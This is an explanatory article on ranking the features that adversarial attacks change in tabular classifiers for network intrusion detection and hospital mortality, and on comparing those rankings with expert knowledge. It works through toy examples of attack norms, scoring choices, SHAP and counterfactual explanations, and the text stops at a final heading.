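# Explaining adversarial attacks on classifiers by ranking the features they change and comparing the ranking with expert knowledge

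## What does it mean to say that an attack exploits an input?

An adversarial attack on a classifier alters an input, usually only slightly, so that the classifier gives a different answer. Researchers have mostly studied such attacks as a security problem, but some have also used them to explain models. When each input consists of named features, such as the duration of a network connection or the level of sodium in a patient's blood, researchers can rank the features by how much the attack changed them, and then ask whether a network engineer or a physician would have expected that ranking. Saying that the attack "exploits" the highest-ranked features can mean several different things, and one of them may be true of a feature when the others are not.

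### The classifier and the search for a perturbation

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set. The running example comes from intrusion detection, the automatic monitoring of network traffic for hostile activity. In *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018) trained classifiers on NSL-KDD, a public benchmark in which each row describes network connections. Its features include duration, count (the number of connections to the same host), logged_in (whether the login succeeded) and num_root (the number of operations performed as root, the most privileged user). The example needs only two labels, "normal" and "attack". The label "attack" describes what the traffic does to the network, not an adversarial attack on the classifier.

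A toy classifier with three of these features shows all the parts. The weights are invented, and the unit for each feature is one standard deviation from its average in the training data:

score = 2 × count − 1 × duration − 0.01 × num_root − 0.19

The classifier labels an input "attack" if its score is positive and "normal" if its score is negative. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary. This boundary is flat for a linear classifier like this one (a plane when there are three features) and curved for a neural network.

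Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the classifier's output is from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per feature, giving the rate at which the loss changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. The size of an entry is the model's sensitivity to that feature. For a connection that really is normal, the toy classifier's loss rises whenever the score rises, so the entries have the same signs and proportions as the weights, 2, −1 and −0.01. A neural network has different sensitivities at different inputs. A gradient-based attack works much like training, except that it adjusts the example and keeps the weights fixed.

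The adjustment is the perturbation, the difference between the attacked input and the original, feature by feature. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, separate two ways of searching for one. Write x for the input, y for its correct label, f for the classifier and δ for the perturbation. The attacker can look for the smallest change that produces an error,

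minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y,

or fix a budget ε in advance and do as much damage as the budget allows,

maximise loss(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the total size of the perturbation. Four norms are in common use. L0 counts the features that changed. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the size of the largest single change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for these norms but do not claim that any of them matches what people perceive as a small change. Which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the norm. Changing three features by 0.25 each gives an L1 size of 0.75, an L2 size of about 0.43 and an L-infinity size of 0.25. Changing one feature by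 0.31 gives a size of 0.31 under all three norms, so it is the smaller perturbation under L1 and L2 but the larger under L-infinity. The choice of norm therefore affects which features an attack changes.

Early attacks targeted classifiers of text and tabular data, but the subject grew large with neural networks and images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that would change an image's label and called the results adversarial examples. The changes were hard to see, yet they left no handwritten digits correctly classified, while much larger random distortion that made the digits barely readable left about half correct. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs much less computation. It computes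 the gradient once and moves every feature by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. Within a few years, researchers were also using attacks to explain models. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, applied attacks to medical records, Marino and colleagues applied them to network traffic, and *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) used attacks on specially hardened networks to show the salient parts of an image. Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, stated the underlying intuition most plainly: attacks "tend to manipulate important features", so whoever can fool a model must know something about how it works.

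### Changed, sensitive, responsible

Suppose an attack turns a "normal" connection into an "attack" one and duration is among the features that moved. To say that the attack exploited duration might mean any of these:

- The attack changed duration.
- The model is sensitive to duration.
- Changing duration caused the wrong answer.

Subtracting the original row from the attacked row shows which features the attack changed. Sensitivity to a feature is a property of the model near that input, whether or not anyone attacks it. The claim that changing a feature caused the new answer is about what would have happened without that change, so it needs a further test. One such test is a restoration test, which sets the feature back to its original value and checks whether the original answer returns.

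Suppose a connection has an average count (0), a duration 0.4 above average and a num_root 1 above average. Its score is −0.6, so the toy classifier correctly labels it "normal". The fast gradient sign method with a step of 0.25 raises count and lowers duration and num_root. This increases the score to 0.1525, and the classifier raises a false alarm.

| Feature | Weight | Change made by the attack | Effect on the score | Score with this feature restored |
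|---|---|---|---|---|
| count | 2 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.3475 ("normal") |
| duration | −1 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.0975 ("normal") |
| num_root | −0.01 | −0.25 | +0.0025 | +0.15 ("attack") |

The attack changed num_root exactly as much as it changed count, yet restoring num_root leaves the false alarm in place. Ranking the three features by size of change would produce a tie, because this attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, not its size. An L2 attack does use the sizes, but it also spreads its changes widely. Rahnama and Tseng's method is built on the idea that attacks pick out important features. But they observe that an L2 attack alters pixels across an entire image, so they have to filter out the weakly changed pixels before presenting the rest as an explanation.

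An attack can also leave a feature unchanged even though the model is sensitive to it, or change one that the model ignores. An attacker who changes only count, by 0.31, also gets the label "attack", and duration stays the same although its weight is still −1. Some attacks, such as projected gradient descent (a many-step relative of the fast gradient sign method), begin from a random point near the original input. A feature to which the model has no sensitivity would then keep its initial random shift, since no gradient moves it back.

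The causal claim is the hardest of the three to make precise. In the table, restoring either count or duration brings back the right answer, so each change was necessary. Neither was sufficient. Raising only count by 0.25, for example, gives a score of −0.1, which is still "normal". With more features, the individual changes can stop being necessary too. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear model has n weights of average size m, a step of ε on every feature can move the score by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of features even though each step stays the same size. If the toy classifier has 100 features with weights of size 0.1 and again starts from −0.6, a step of 0.25 on every feature adds 2.5 to the score, 0.025 from each. Restoring any one feature leaves the classification wrong, yet it would be odd to conclude that none of them contributed to the error. In such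 a case only a group of changes can be the cause, and a list that ranks features one at a time has no good way to show that.

### Where attribution fits

An attack ranking is one kind of post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour produced after training without changing the model. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes the gradient itself as a simple post-hoc explanation. The most studied kind is attribution, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to one prediction.

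*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known attribution method. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the input's feature values one at a time, and records how far the expected prediction shifts at each step. Because the size of a shift can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all orders. The resulting values add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the average one. For a linear model with independent features, each value is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. On the toy connection, before any attack, that gives 0 for count, −0.4 for duration and −0.01 for num_root, which together lead from an average score of −0.19 to the actual −0.6. Count gets 0 because SHAP compares this connection with an average one, and this connection has an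 average count. The model is still more sensitive to count than to any other feature, and two thirds of the attack's effect comes from changing it, because the gradient measures the effect of a small further change.

So we cannot infer an attack ranking from an attribution, and the reverse inference is no safer. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) compares SHAP values on clean and attacked traffic and finds that the feature Number keeps its importance while others, such as header length, shift markedly. The paper takes this stability to suggest that Number is robust to manipulation. It may be, but in the toy example the SHAP value of num_root moved only from −0.01 to −0.0075, even though the attack changed num_root as much as any other feature.

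El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a larger test, reported in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. They attacked a neural network trained on network traffic, repaired the altered records to obey network protocols, and checked whether attribution methods identified the perturbed features. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs around one input, had a top-1 recovery rate of 0.064 and gave perturbed features a mean rank of 73. A version that follows the protocol rules did better, with a recovery rate of 0.152 and a mean rank of 41.2, but still missed in most cases. Some of the failures may be due to the attacks used, which included the fast gradient sign method. It moves every feature by the same step, so no feature clearly changes the most.

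### Why the features need names

The comparison with experts is the first step that depends on the features having names. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, using the most damaging perturbation possible for its size, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They remark that a human observer would not readily recognise that the perturbation had anything to do with the difference between a 3 and a 7. A ranked list of the pixels would hardly help. A given pixel may fall on a dog's ear in one photograph and on grass in the next, so nobody has an opinion about its importance in general, and the average of its changes over a thousand photographs does not describe anything in particular.

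Duration means the same thing in every row of a table of connections, so it makes sense to average its changes over many connections. For the same reason, a network engineer can have expectations about it, for example that a flood of very short connections to one host looks like an attempt to overwhelm it. This is domain knowledge about traffic, which the engineer had before anyone trained a classifier.

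Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) make the same contrast in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, writing that tabular features "are not interchangeable like pixels". In their example, a loan officer would check an applicant's income, so an applicant who wants to mislead the bank's model does better to misstate something the officer will ignore, such as the number of pets, provided the model responds to it. Their attack looks for such differences between the weight the classifier gives each feature and the weight an expert would give it. Their experiments estimated the expert's weights from each feature's correlation with the outcome rather than asking experts. If the number of pets ranks near the top of an attack ranking, a loan officer can tell at once that something is wrong, which no one could do for a pixel.

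Features in a table have names, but unlike pixels they may not share a scale. A table may hold seconds, counts, percentages and yes-or-no entries, so a change of 1 means something different in each column. Determining which feature an attack changed most therefore requires choosing a common unit. Marino and colleagues used each feature's standard deviation in the training data, as the toy example does.

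### The same search run backwards

In the network study used as the running case, Marino and colleagues looked for ways to correct errors rather than cause them. They started with connections that their classifiers had misclassified and searched for the smallest modification that would make the answer right. If x₀ is the misclassified connection and x̂ the modified one, the search minimises a weighted squared distance between the two, while requiring that the classifier give x̂ the true label of x₀ and that every feature stay between its lowest and highest values in the training data. The explanation is the difference x₀ − x̂, averaged over many errors. Its sign is opposite to that of the perturbation, so a positive entry for count means that, on average, the misclassified connections had higher counts than the modified versions that the classifier labelled correctly.

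For normal connections misclassified as denial of service (an attempt to make a machine unavailable by overloading it), the original durations were all zero and the modified ones were longer. The search needs only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. According to the paper, the same procedure could also deceive the classifier, by starting from a correct classification and searching for a change that produces a wrong one. Baniecki and Biecek similarly distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations, which alter an input to interpret the model rather than deceive it.

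An ordinary attack creates the error it exploits, so its perturbation describes a weakness that real traffic may never expose. The backward search starts from an error the model made on a real, unmodified record, and the zero durations were already in the data. That is a good reason to find its output more useful for debugging, but it does not establish what caused the error. The modified connections differ from the originals in several features at once, so a bar chart of average differences cannot show whether a longer duration would have been enough by itself, or whether the correction would have worked with duration left at zero. Marino and colleagues describe the features they found as "responsible for the misclassification", but they measured how far each feature moved as the search corrected the classification.

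## How is an attack turned into a ranking of features?

An attack produces a separate perturbation for each input, while an attack ranking is one list for a whole set of inputs. To get from perturbations to a ranking, a researcher has to

1. choose the inputs and the attack direction,
2. put the features on a common scale,
3. run the attack on each input,
4. subtract the original input from the attacked one,
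5. combine the changes to each feature into one score, and
6. sort the features by that score.

Steps 4 and 6 are plain arithmetic. The others involve choices, and each choice can change the order of the list.

### Inputs, direction and scale

Marino and colleagues start from real errors, but Sun and colleagues start from patients whom their model classified correctly, so their rankings describe errors that a small change to the record could cause. Both studies keep the two attack directions separate. With the toy classifier from the previous section, an attack from "normal" to "attack" raises count and an attack in the opposite direction lowers it, so averaging the two could hide the feature that the model is most sensitive to.

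Marino and colleagues measure changes in standard deviations, whereas Sun and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. The choice matters because the attack is computed in these units. Suppose a linear classifier is equally sensitive to two features per standard deviation, but one ranges over 40 standard deviations because of a few extreme values and the other over 5. If the researcher standardises the features, the attack with the smallest L2 size changes both equally. If the researcher scales them by range, the attack changes the feature with the extreme values eight times as much in the rescaled units, because a full-range step in that feature moves the score eight times as far. Sun and colleagues limit this problem by replacing outliers before they rescale.

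Even on a common scale, changes of the same size can be more noticeable in some features than in others. A small change can look unusual in a feature with a narrow distribution, so He and colleagues score how strongly attacks disturb such features. The score was 0.13 for L-infinity attacks on a logistic regression and 3.37 for fast gradient sign method attacks on a transformer-based model.

### The smallest correction

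In symbols, the search that Marino and colleagues use is

minimise (x̂ − x₀)ᵀ Q (x̂ − x₀)

subject to the classifier giving x̂ the desired class ŷ, and x_min ≤ x̂ ≤ x_max.

As before, x₀ is the original record and x̂ the modified one, and the limits come from the training data. Q is a matrix of weights. If Q is diagonal, the formula multiplies each feature's squared change by its weight and adds the results.

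Standard deep-learning software cannot easily handle the condition on the class, so they replace it with a penalty:

minimise α × I × H + (x̂ − x₀)ᵀ Q (x̂ − x₀).

H is the loss for the desired class, α is its weight, and I equals 1 while the classifier gives the wrong class and 0 once it gives the desired one. At first, the gradient of H moves the record towards the desired class. When the label changes, the H term disappears and only the distance term remains, which pulls the record back towards the original. The search therefore tends not to go far beyond the decision boundary.

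For a linear classifier, we can work out the smallest perturbation by hand. The toy connection had a score of −0.6, and the smallest perturbation that brings it to zero is +0.24 for count, −0.12 for duration and −0.0012 for num_root. (Any slightly larger step in the same direction changes the label.) These changes are proportional to the classifier's weights, so they rank the features by sensitivity, whereas the fast gradient sign method changed all three by the same amount. This ranking assumes that Q weights every feature equally. If Q gives changes to count a weight of 4 and keeps the others at 1, the perturbation becomes +0.15, −0.30 and −0.003. Duration now ranks first, although the classifier and the connection are the same.

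The weights in an attack can contain expert opinion, which affects any comparison between its ranking and expert knowledge. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that LowProFool, the attack by Ballet and colleagues, uses weights in this way. LowProFool favours features that experts consider less critical, so its ranking would tend to disagree with theirs by design, and the disagreement would be poor evidence that the model had learned something strange.

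The range limits have a similar effect on individual features. A connection with zero duration can only become longer, so when the search changes its duration, only the size of the change is informative.

Categorical features, such as the type of network service, need extra treatment. Marino and colleagues round the modified values before checking the classifier's label, so that a fractional category cannot count as a successful correction. They then compare the categories before and after in a histogram, because service types cannot be meaningfully averaged.

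### A sparse attack on medical records

Sun and colleagues attacked a recurrent neural network (a model that reads a sequence step by step) that predicted whether hospital patients would die. Each patient's record held 19 measurements at 48 hourly points, or 912 entries. They wanted to change few of these entries, partly because a record altered to add both hypertension and heart failure arguably describes a different patient.

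Their attack minimises

max(Z_old − Z_new, −κ) + λ‖X̃ − X‖₁,

where X is the original record, X̃ the altered one, and Z_old and Z_new are the network's raw scores for its current answer and for the answer the attack is aiming at. The constant κ, commonly 0, sets how clearly the new answer has to win. The second term is the L1 size of the perturbation, and a larger λ makes changes more expensive. Each round of the algorithm has three parts. It takes a gradient step that favours the new answer. It then shrinks every change by λ, which returns entries that have moved by less than λ to their original values. Finally, it checks the label and stops if the answer has changed. The shrinking step is what produces exact zeros, so most entries end up untouched.

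Running the attack with several values of λ gives several altered versions of each record. To choose among them, Sun and colleagues compute

D = √(M² + 2P²),

where M is the largest change to any entry and P is the share of entries changed, and keep the version with the lowest D. Suppose one version changes 2% of the entries by at most 0.20 and another changes 15% by at most 0.05. Their values of D are about 0.20 and 0.22, so the first one wins even though its largest change is four times as big.

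The susceptibility score then combines the chosen versions across patients. For each measurement at each hour, the score is the largest absolute change in any patient multiplied by the share of patients in whom the attack changed that entry. Adding up the 48 hourly scores gives one total for each measurement, such as sodium or creatinine, and these totals determine the ranking.

### A network that predicts the perturbation

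Both of these searches run separately for every input and need the model's gradients, which some classifiers, such as random forests, do not have. Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *FIMAP* (feature importance by minimal adversarial perturbation), get around both problems with two neural networks. They first train a surrogate, s, to copy the answers of the original classifier. They then freeze s and train a second network, g, which takes an input x and returns a perturbation g(x). Training g minimises

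loss(s(x + g(x)), opposite label) + λ‖g(x)‖²,

summed over the training inputs. The first part rewards perturbations that change the surrogate's answer, and the second keeps them small. Once training is finished, g gives the perturbation for a new input in a single pass, and the sizes of its entries rank the features for that input.

On a simple two-feature dataset, LIME took 214 seconds to explain 2,000 predictions of a random forest. FIMAP took 53.5 seconds to train and about 0.013 seconds to explain all 2,000 predictions. With the signs reversed, FIMAP's perturbations pointed in nearly the same directions as LIME's coefficients (the average cosine similarity was 0.936, where 1 means identical directions). This is expected because LIME reports the weights of a local linear model, and the smallest L2 perturbation of a linear model is proportional to its weights. In the toy connection, count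 had a SHAP value of 0 despite its large weight, so FIMAP's results are not always comparable to SHAP's, although the FIMAP paper says they are.

FIMAP is fast, but its ranking describes the surrogate rather than the original classifier. On a dataset of incomes with mixed features, the surrogate's accuracy was 0.882, and about 15% of the perturbations failed to produce the opposite label. Mixed features also make changes hard to compare. In one example, FIMAP changed a person's age from 36 to 40.5 and their race from Black to White, and Chapman-Rounds and colleagues ask which change is more substantial. They apply a fixed penalty for each changed category, and they had to set it well above the penalty for quantities (2.0 against 0.1) to stop the network from changing too many categories. There is no common unit for setting that penalty, so whether race ranks above age depends partly on a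 number the researcher chose.

### Combining the changes

Suppose an attack on five inputs has produced the following changes to three features, all in standard deviations:

- A: 2.0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0
- B: 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3
- C: 0.6, −0.6, 0.6, −0.6, 0

Four common scores give these results:

| Score | A | B | C | Ranked first | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.48 | C | How far does the attack move the feature on average? |
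| Frequency of change | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 | B | In what share of inputs does the attack move the feature? |
| Largest change × frequency | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.48 | A | How large can the change be, discounted if it is rare? |
| Signed mean | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0 | A | How far does the attack move the feature in one consistent direction? |

So each of the three features can come first, with the same attack on the same inputs.

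Sun and colleagues calculate a feature's susceptibility score by multiplying its largest change by its frequency of change. They explain the score as the expected maximum perturbation, but the expected size of the perturbation is the mean absolute change, which equals the frequency multiplied by the average size of the nonzero changes. For A, that is 0.4 × 1.05 = 0.42. The susceptibility score replaces 1.05 with the maximum, 2.0, so one unusual input can decide the order. Without the first input, A's score falls from 0.80 to 0.025 and A drops from first place to last. The maximum also tends to grow as researchers add records, since a new record can raise it but not lower it.

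Sun and colleagues point out that records far from the decision boundary need larger perturbations, so the change of 2.0 may mean only that the model was very sure about that input. They repeated their calculation on five subsets of the data and reported the spread, which gives some protection against the influence of a single extreme patient.

Frequency is less useful for ranking features under an L2 attack, which spreads its changes so widely that nearly every feature would score close to 1. The score makes sense for a sparse attack, which leaves some entries exactly unchanged, or after the researcher has discarded small changes. Rahnama and Tseng filter out the weak changes, divide the input into segments and rank the segments by the proportion of their entries that remain. The choice of threshold can greatly alter the ranking. If we ignore changes below 0.5 in the example, the frequencies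 become 0.2 for A, 0 for B and 0.8 for C, and B falls from first place to last.

Frequency also gives every changed feature full credit, no matter how many others changed with it. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposes dividing the credit, so that when c features change, each gets 1/c. The scores of A, B and C become 0.13, 0.53 and 0.33, which add up to 1 before rounding. B gains because it was the only feature changed in the fifth input.

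Even normalised frequency cannot distinguish necessary changes from irrelevant ones, as Albini and colleagues show with a small logical model. The model outputs "yes" if x₁ is on and either x₂ is on or both x₃ and x₄ are on. If x₁ to x₅ all start on and are then switched off, the output becomes "no", and normalised frequency gives each of the five changes a score of 1/5, although x₁ is necessary for a "yes" and x₅ is not part of the rule. Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, average each change's effect over all the orders in which the changes could be made. They give 7/12 to x₁, 3/12 to x₂, 1/12 each to x₃ and x₄, and 0 to x₅. Computing them requires running the model on combinations of the old and new values, and a list of changes does not contain those results.

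The signed mean, which Marino and colleagues use, is the only one of the four scores that shows the direction of change, so it is easy to compare with an expert's expectations, such as that misclassified connections were too short. But C has a signed mean of zero because its changes cancel out, even though its mean absolute change is the largest. A zero in a chart of signed means can mean either that the attack didn't change the feature or that it raised the feature in some samples and lowered it in others. Reporting the mean absolute change as well would distinguish the two cases.

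### Scores that do not measure the change

Some rankings that appear in studies of attacks do not use the perturbation's size at all. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, compute two such scores:

mean absolute gradient of feature i = average of |∂loss/∂xᵢ|

SHAP drift of feature i = average of |φᵢ(x′) − φᵢ(x)|

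Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i, x the original input and x′ the attacked one. The mean absolute gradient measures sensitivity on the original inputs and can be computed without an attack. SHAP drift measures how much an attack alters the explanation of the model's output.

Both scores break the tie that the fast gradient sign method produced in the toy example. The gradients for count, duration and num_root have sizes in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0.01, and their SHAP values drift by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.0025. For a linear model with independent features, the drift is the feature's weight multiplied by its change, so it depends on both the model's sensitivity to the feature and how much the feature changed.

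The relation does not hold when features interact. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, x₁ and x₂, whose averages are both zero. Each one then has a SHAP value of half the product. If both start at 1 and an attack raises only x₂ to 2, the SHAP value of x₁ doubles from 0.5 to 1 even though x₁ has not changed. A feature that the attack did not change can therefore rank highly by drift. Rajhans and Khawarey report that the features with high gradients overlap with those with high drift in their phishing data, although they name different features as examples for the two scores. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* uses a variant that records how many places each feature moves in the SHAP ranking. This also measures the change in the explanation rather than in the input.

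Measuring how each change affects the model's output is a more direct and better way to find out which changes mattered. In *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023) discuss a credit card applicant whose score rises from 0.2 to 0.95 when age goes from 20 to 28 and salary from $1,200 to $4,000. To find out which change contributed more, they average the effect of each change with and without the other, and attribute 53.3% of the increase to salary and 46.7% to age. Unlike ordinary SHAP values, these shares are based on a comparison between the original input and the altered one.

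*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) instead measures how often changing a single feature is enough to change the classifier's answer. This requires a separate attack for each feature, restricted to changing that feature. For the toy connection, raising count by just over 0.3 is enough, and so is lowering duration by just over 0.6. Using num_root alone would require changing it by 60 standard deviations, which the limits on observed values would almost certainly rule out.

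### Minimal perturbations as counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states how an input would have had to differ for the model to give another answer. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have granted the loan if her salary had been €5,000 higher and she had had one outstanding loan fewer. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that researchers find both kinds of object by solving the same problem:

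minimise d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y_desired).

The first term keeps the new input x′ close to the original x, and the second pushes the model's output towards the desired one. Some researchers have concluded that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing under different names. Freiesleben disagrees, and his main argument uses an imaginary classifier that is always right. The closest input to a handwritten 3 that this classifier would label as a 9 is an image that really does look like a 9. That image is a counterfactual, but the classifier has no adversarial examples because it never mislabels an input.

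He therefore defines a counterfactual as the closest input that gets a different answer, whether or not that answer is correct. An adversarial example must be wrongly classified, and only needs to be close enough for the attacker's purposes. By these definitions, the corrected connections of Marino and colleagues are approximate counterfactuals rather than adversarial examples, since the classifier now labels them correctly.

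It is harder to tell whether the model misclassifies the altered patients of Sun and colleagues. When its prediction switches from "survives" to "dies" after a change in creatinine, the new prediction is an error only if a patient with the altered values would have survived, and there is no such patient to check. If the change is tiny, it seems safe to assume the patient would have survived. If it is large, the new prediction may be correct, and a high rank for creatinine may reflect sound medical reasoning. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) avoids the question by distinguishing adversarial examples by the small size of their perturbations instead of by misclassification. That works for reusing counterfactuals as training examples, but it doesn't show whether the model made a mistake.

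Requiring a counterfactual to be the closest input helps keep irrelevant features out of the ranking. In Freiesleben's example, two altered loan applications both succeed, and their only difference is that the more distant one also changes the applicant's gender, which doesn't affect the model's output. Anyone who saw only that application would think gender was part of the reason it succeeded. Attacks that accept a close input rather than the closest can also change features that don't affect the output, as the fast gradient sign method did with num_root.

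When an attack looks for the smallest change, it can produce the same ranking as a counterfactual explanation. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares a standard counterfactual method with two attacks, DeepFool and the one by Carlini and Wagner. It shows that, under suitable settings, all three give the same perturbation for a model that is linear near the input. This perturbation is the gap between the current score and the target score, multiplied by the weights and divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the toy connection it is again +0.24, −0.12 and −0.0012. With other settings the solutions can differ, but the upper bound on the difference shrinks as the input gets closer to the decision boundary.

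In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) attack a compressed representation of an image so that the result stays realistic, then score how much a set of named image descriptors has changed. Combining these scores over many images gives a global ranking of the descriptors, which a list of pixels could not provide.

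Freiesleben also distinguishes changing the model's output from changing the outcome in the world. The rejected applicant may need years to raise her salary, and by then the bank may turn her down because of her age or use a different model. Similarly, a ranking with creatinine at the top means that changing the creatinine entry readily changes the prediction, not that treating the patient's creatinine would change the chance of survival.

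## Why do different attacks rank the same model's features differently?

Two researchers can attack the same trained model on the same records, combine the changes with the same formula, and still get different rankings. The norm, the units of the features and the search method all affect which features the attack changes. This is easiest to see with a linear classifier, because we can calculate its smallest perturbation exactly.

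### The smallest perturbation under each norm

Suppose a linear classifier has three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, with weights 3, 2 and 0.5, and a record's score is 6 above the decision boundary. To reach the boundary, the changes to the features have to satisfy

3δ₁ + 2δ₂ + 0.5δ₃ = −6.

Infinitely many perturbations do this, and the norm determines which of them is the smallest.

L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, so a unit of change counts the same in every feature. Lowering x₁ by one unit lowers the score by 3, more than a one-unit change in any other feature, so the solution with the smallest total lowers x₁ by 2 and leaves the other features unchanged.

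The L-infinity size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single feature. Once x₁ has moved, moving x₂ and x₃ equally far adds nothing to the size, so all three features move by the same amount. Together they lower the score by 5.5 per unit, so each has to fall by 6/5.5, or about 1.09.

L2 squares the changes, so each further step in a feature adds more to the total than the last. At the minimum, the effect of a small further step divided by the amount it adds to the total must be equal for all features, since otherwise shifting some of the change from one feature to another would reduce the total. The effect of a step is proportional to the feature's weight, and the amount it adds is proportional to the change already made. The changes are therefore proportional to the weights, and lowering the score by 6 requires changing each feature by 6/(3² + 2² + 0.5²), or about 0.453, times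 its weight.

| Norm | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Size | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | x₁ first, the others tied |
| L2 | −1.36 | −0.91 | −0.23 | 1.65 | x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| L-infinity | −1.09 | −1.09 | −1.09 | 1.09 | three-way tie |

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give a general formula for Lp norms, which raise each change to the power p before adding. The size of the change to feature i is

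|δᵢ| = |score| × |wᵢ|^(q−1) / Σⱼ|wⱼ|^q, where q = p/(p − 1).

When p is 2, q is also 2, and the changes are proportional to the weights. As p grows, q − 1 approaches 0 and the changes become equal. As p falls towards 1, q grows without limit and the change concentrates on the feature with the largest weight. At p = 1.5, the changes are already 1.54, 0.68 and 0.04. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) derives the L1 limit and shows that if several features share the largest weight, every way of dividing the change among them is equally small. With weights of 3, 3 and 0.5, an L1 attack could lower x₁ by 2, x₂ by 2 or both by 1, so the order of those two features would depend on the software.

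According to the formula, a feature with a larger weight never changes less than one with a smaller weight. So for a linear model with two classes and no limits on the features, switching between these norms can create or break ties but cannot rank x₂ above x₁. Limiting how far x₁ can change can put x₂ first. For example, if x₁ can fall by only 0.5, an L1 attack lowers it by 0.5, which reduces the score by 1.5, and then lowers x₂ by 2.25.

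With more than two classes, the norm can also affect which class the attack reaches first, because DeepFool moves the input toward the nearest class boundary. Suppose two other classes, A and B, both score 6 points below the current class, and the differences between their weights and the current class's weights are (3, 0, 0) for A and (1, 2.5, 2) for B. Under L1, A's boundary is nearer (at distance 2, against 2.4 for B), and the attack changes only x₁. Under L2, B's boundary is nearer (1.79, against 2 for A), and the attack changes x₂ the most and x₁ the least. Fixing the target class in advance prevents the norm from changing which class the attack reaches.

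### Weights and units

Under the weighted distance δᵀQδ that Marino and colleagues use, the argument about costs still works, except that the cost of a further step is now proportional to Qδ, which gives

δ = −6 × Q⁻¹w / (wᵀQ⁻¹w).

The change is proportional to Q⁻¹ times the weights, so a heavier penalty on count put duration first in the previous section.

Q can also make the penalty for changing one feature depend on the change to another, so even a feature that the model ignores can rank highly. For example, if two features have weights of 1 and 0, and Q is the inverse of a correlation matrix in which their correlation is 0.8, then Q⁻¹w is (1, 0.8). The attack moves the ignored feature 80% as far as the other one because moving both together counts as a smaller change under this Q than moving one alone.

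Changing a feature's unit can affect the ranking in the same way as changing its weight. Suppose x₃ is a length in millimetres and someone converts it to centimetres. Its weight becomes 5, and the classifier still gives every record the same score. But an L1 attack now changes only x₃, by 1.2 centimetres, and an L2 attack changes the three features by 0.47, 0.32 and 0.79, so x₃ now ranks first in both. The L-infinity attack changes each feature by 0.6, so the features tie when x₃ is in centimetres. In millimetres, the change to x₃ is 6, ten times the change to each of the others.

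Standardising the features, as Marino and colleagues did, avoids the arbitrary choice between millimetres and centimetres. For an L2 attack, this is equivalent to keeping the original units and setting each feature's weight in Q to one divided by that feature's variance. Standardising therefore treats a change of one standard deviation as equally large in every feature. This may be reasonable, but it is an assumption made by the researcher rather than a property of the model.

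Categorical features create a similar problem. Researchers usually split such a feature into one yes-or-no column per category. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a review, identifies the fast gradient sign method as the most used attack in its field. It notes that the method changes all these columns, which partly switches on several categories at once. If a feature has 50 categories and the step is 0.1, the changes to its columns add up to 5, compared with 0.1 for a numerical feature. If the columns are ranked separately instead, all 50 tie with each other.

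### When the gradient varies

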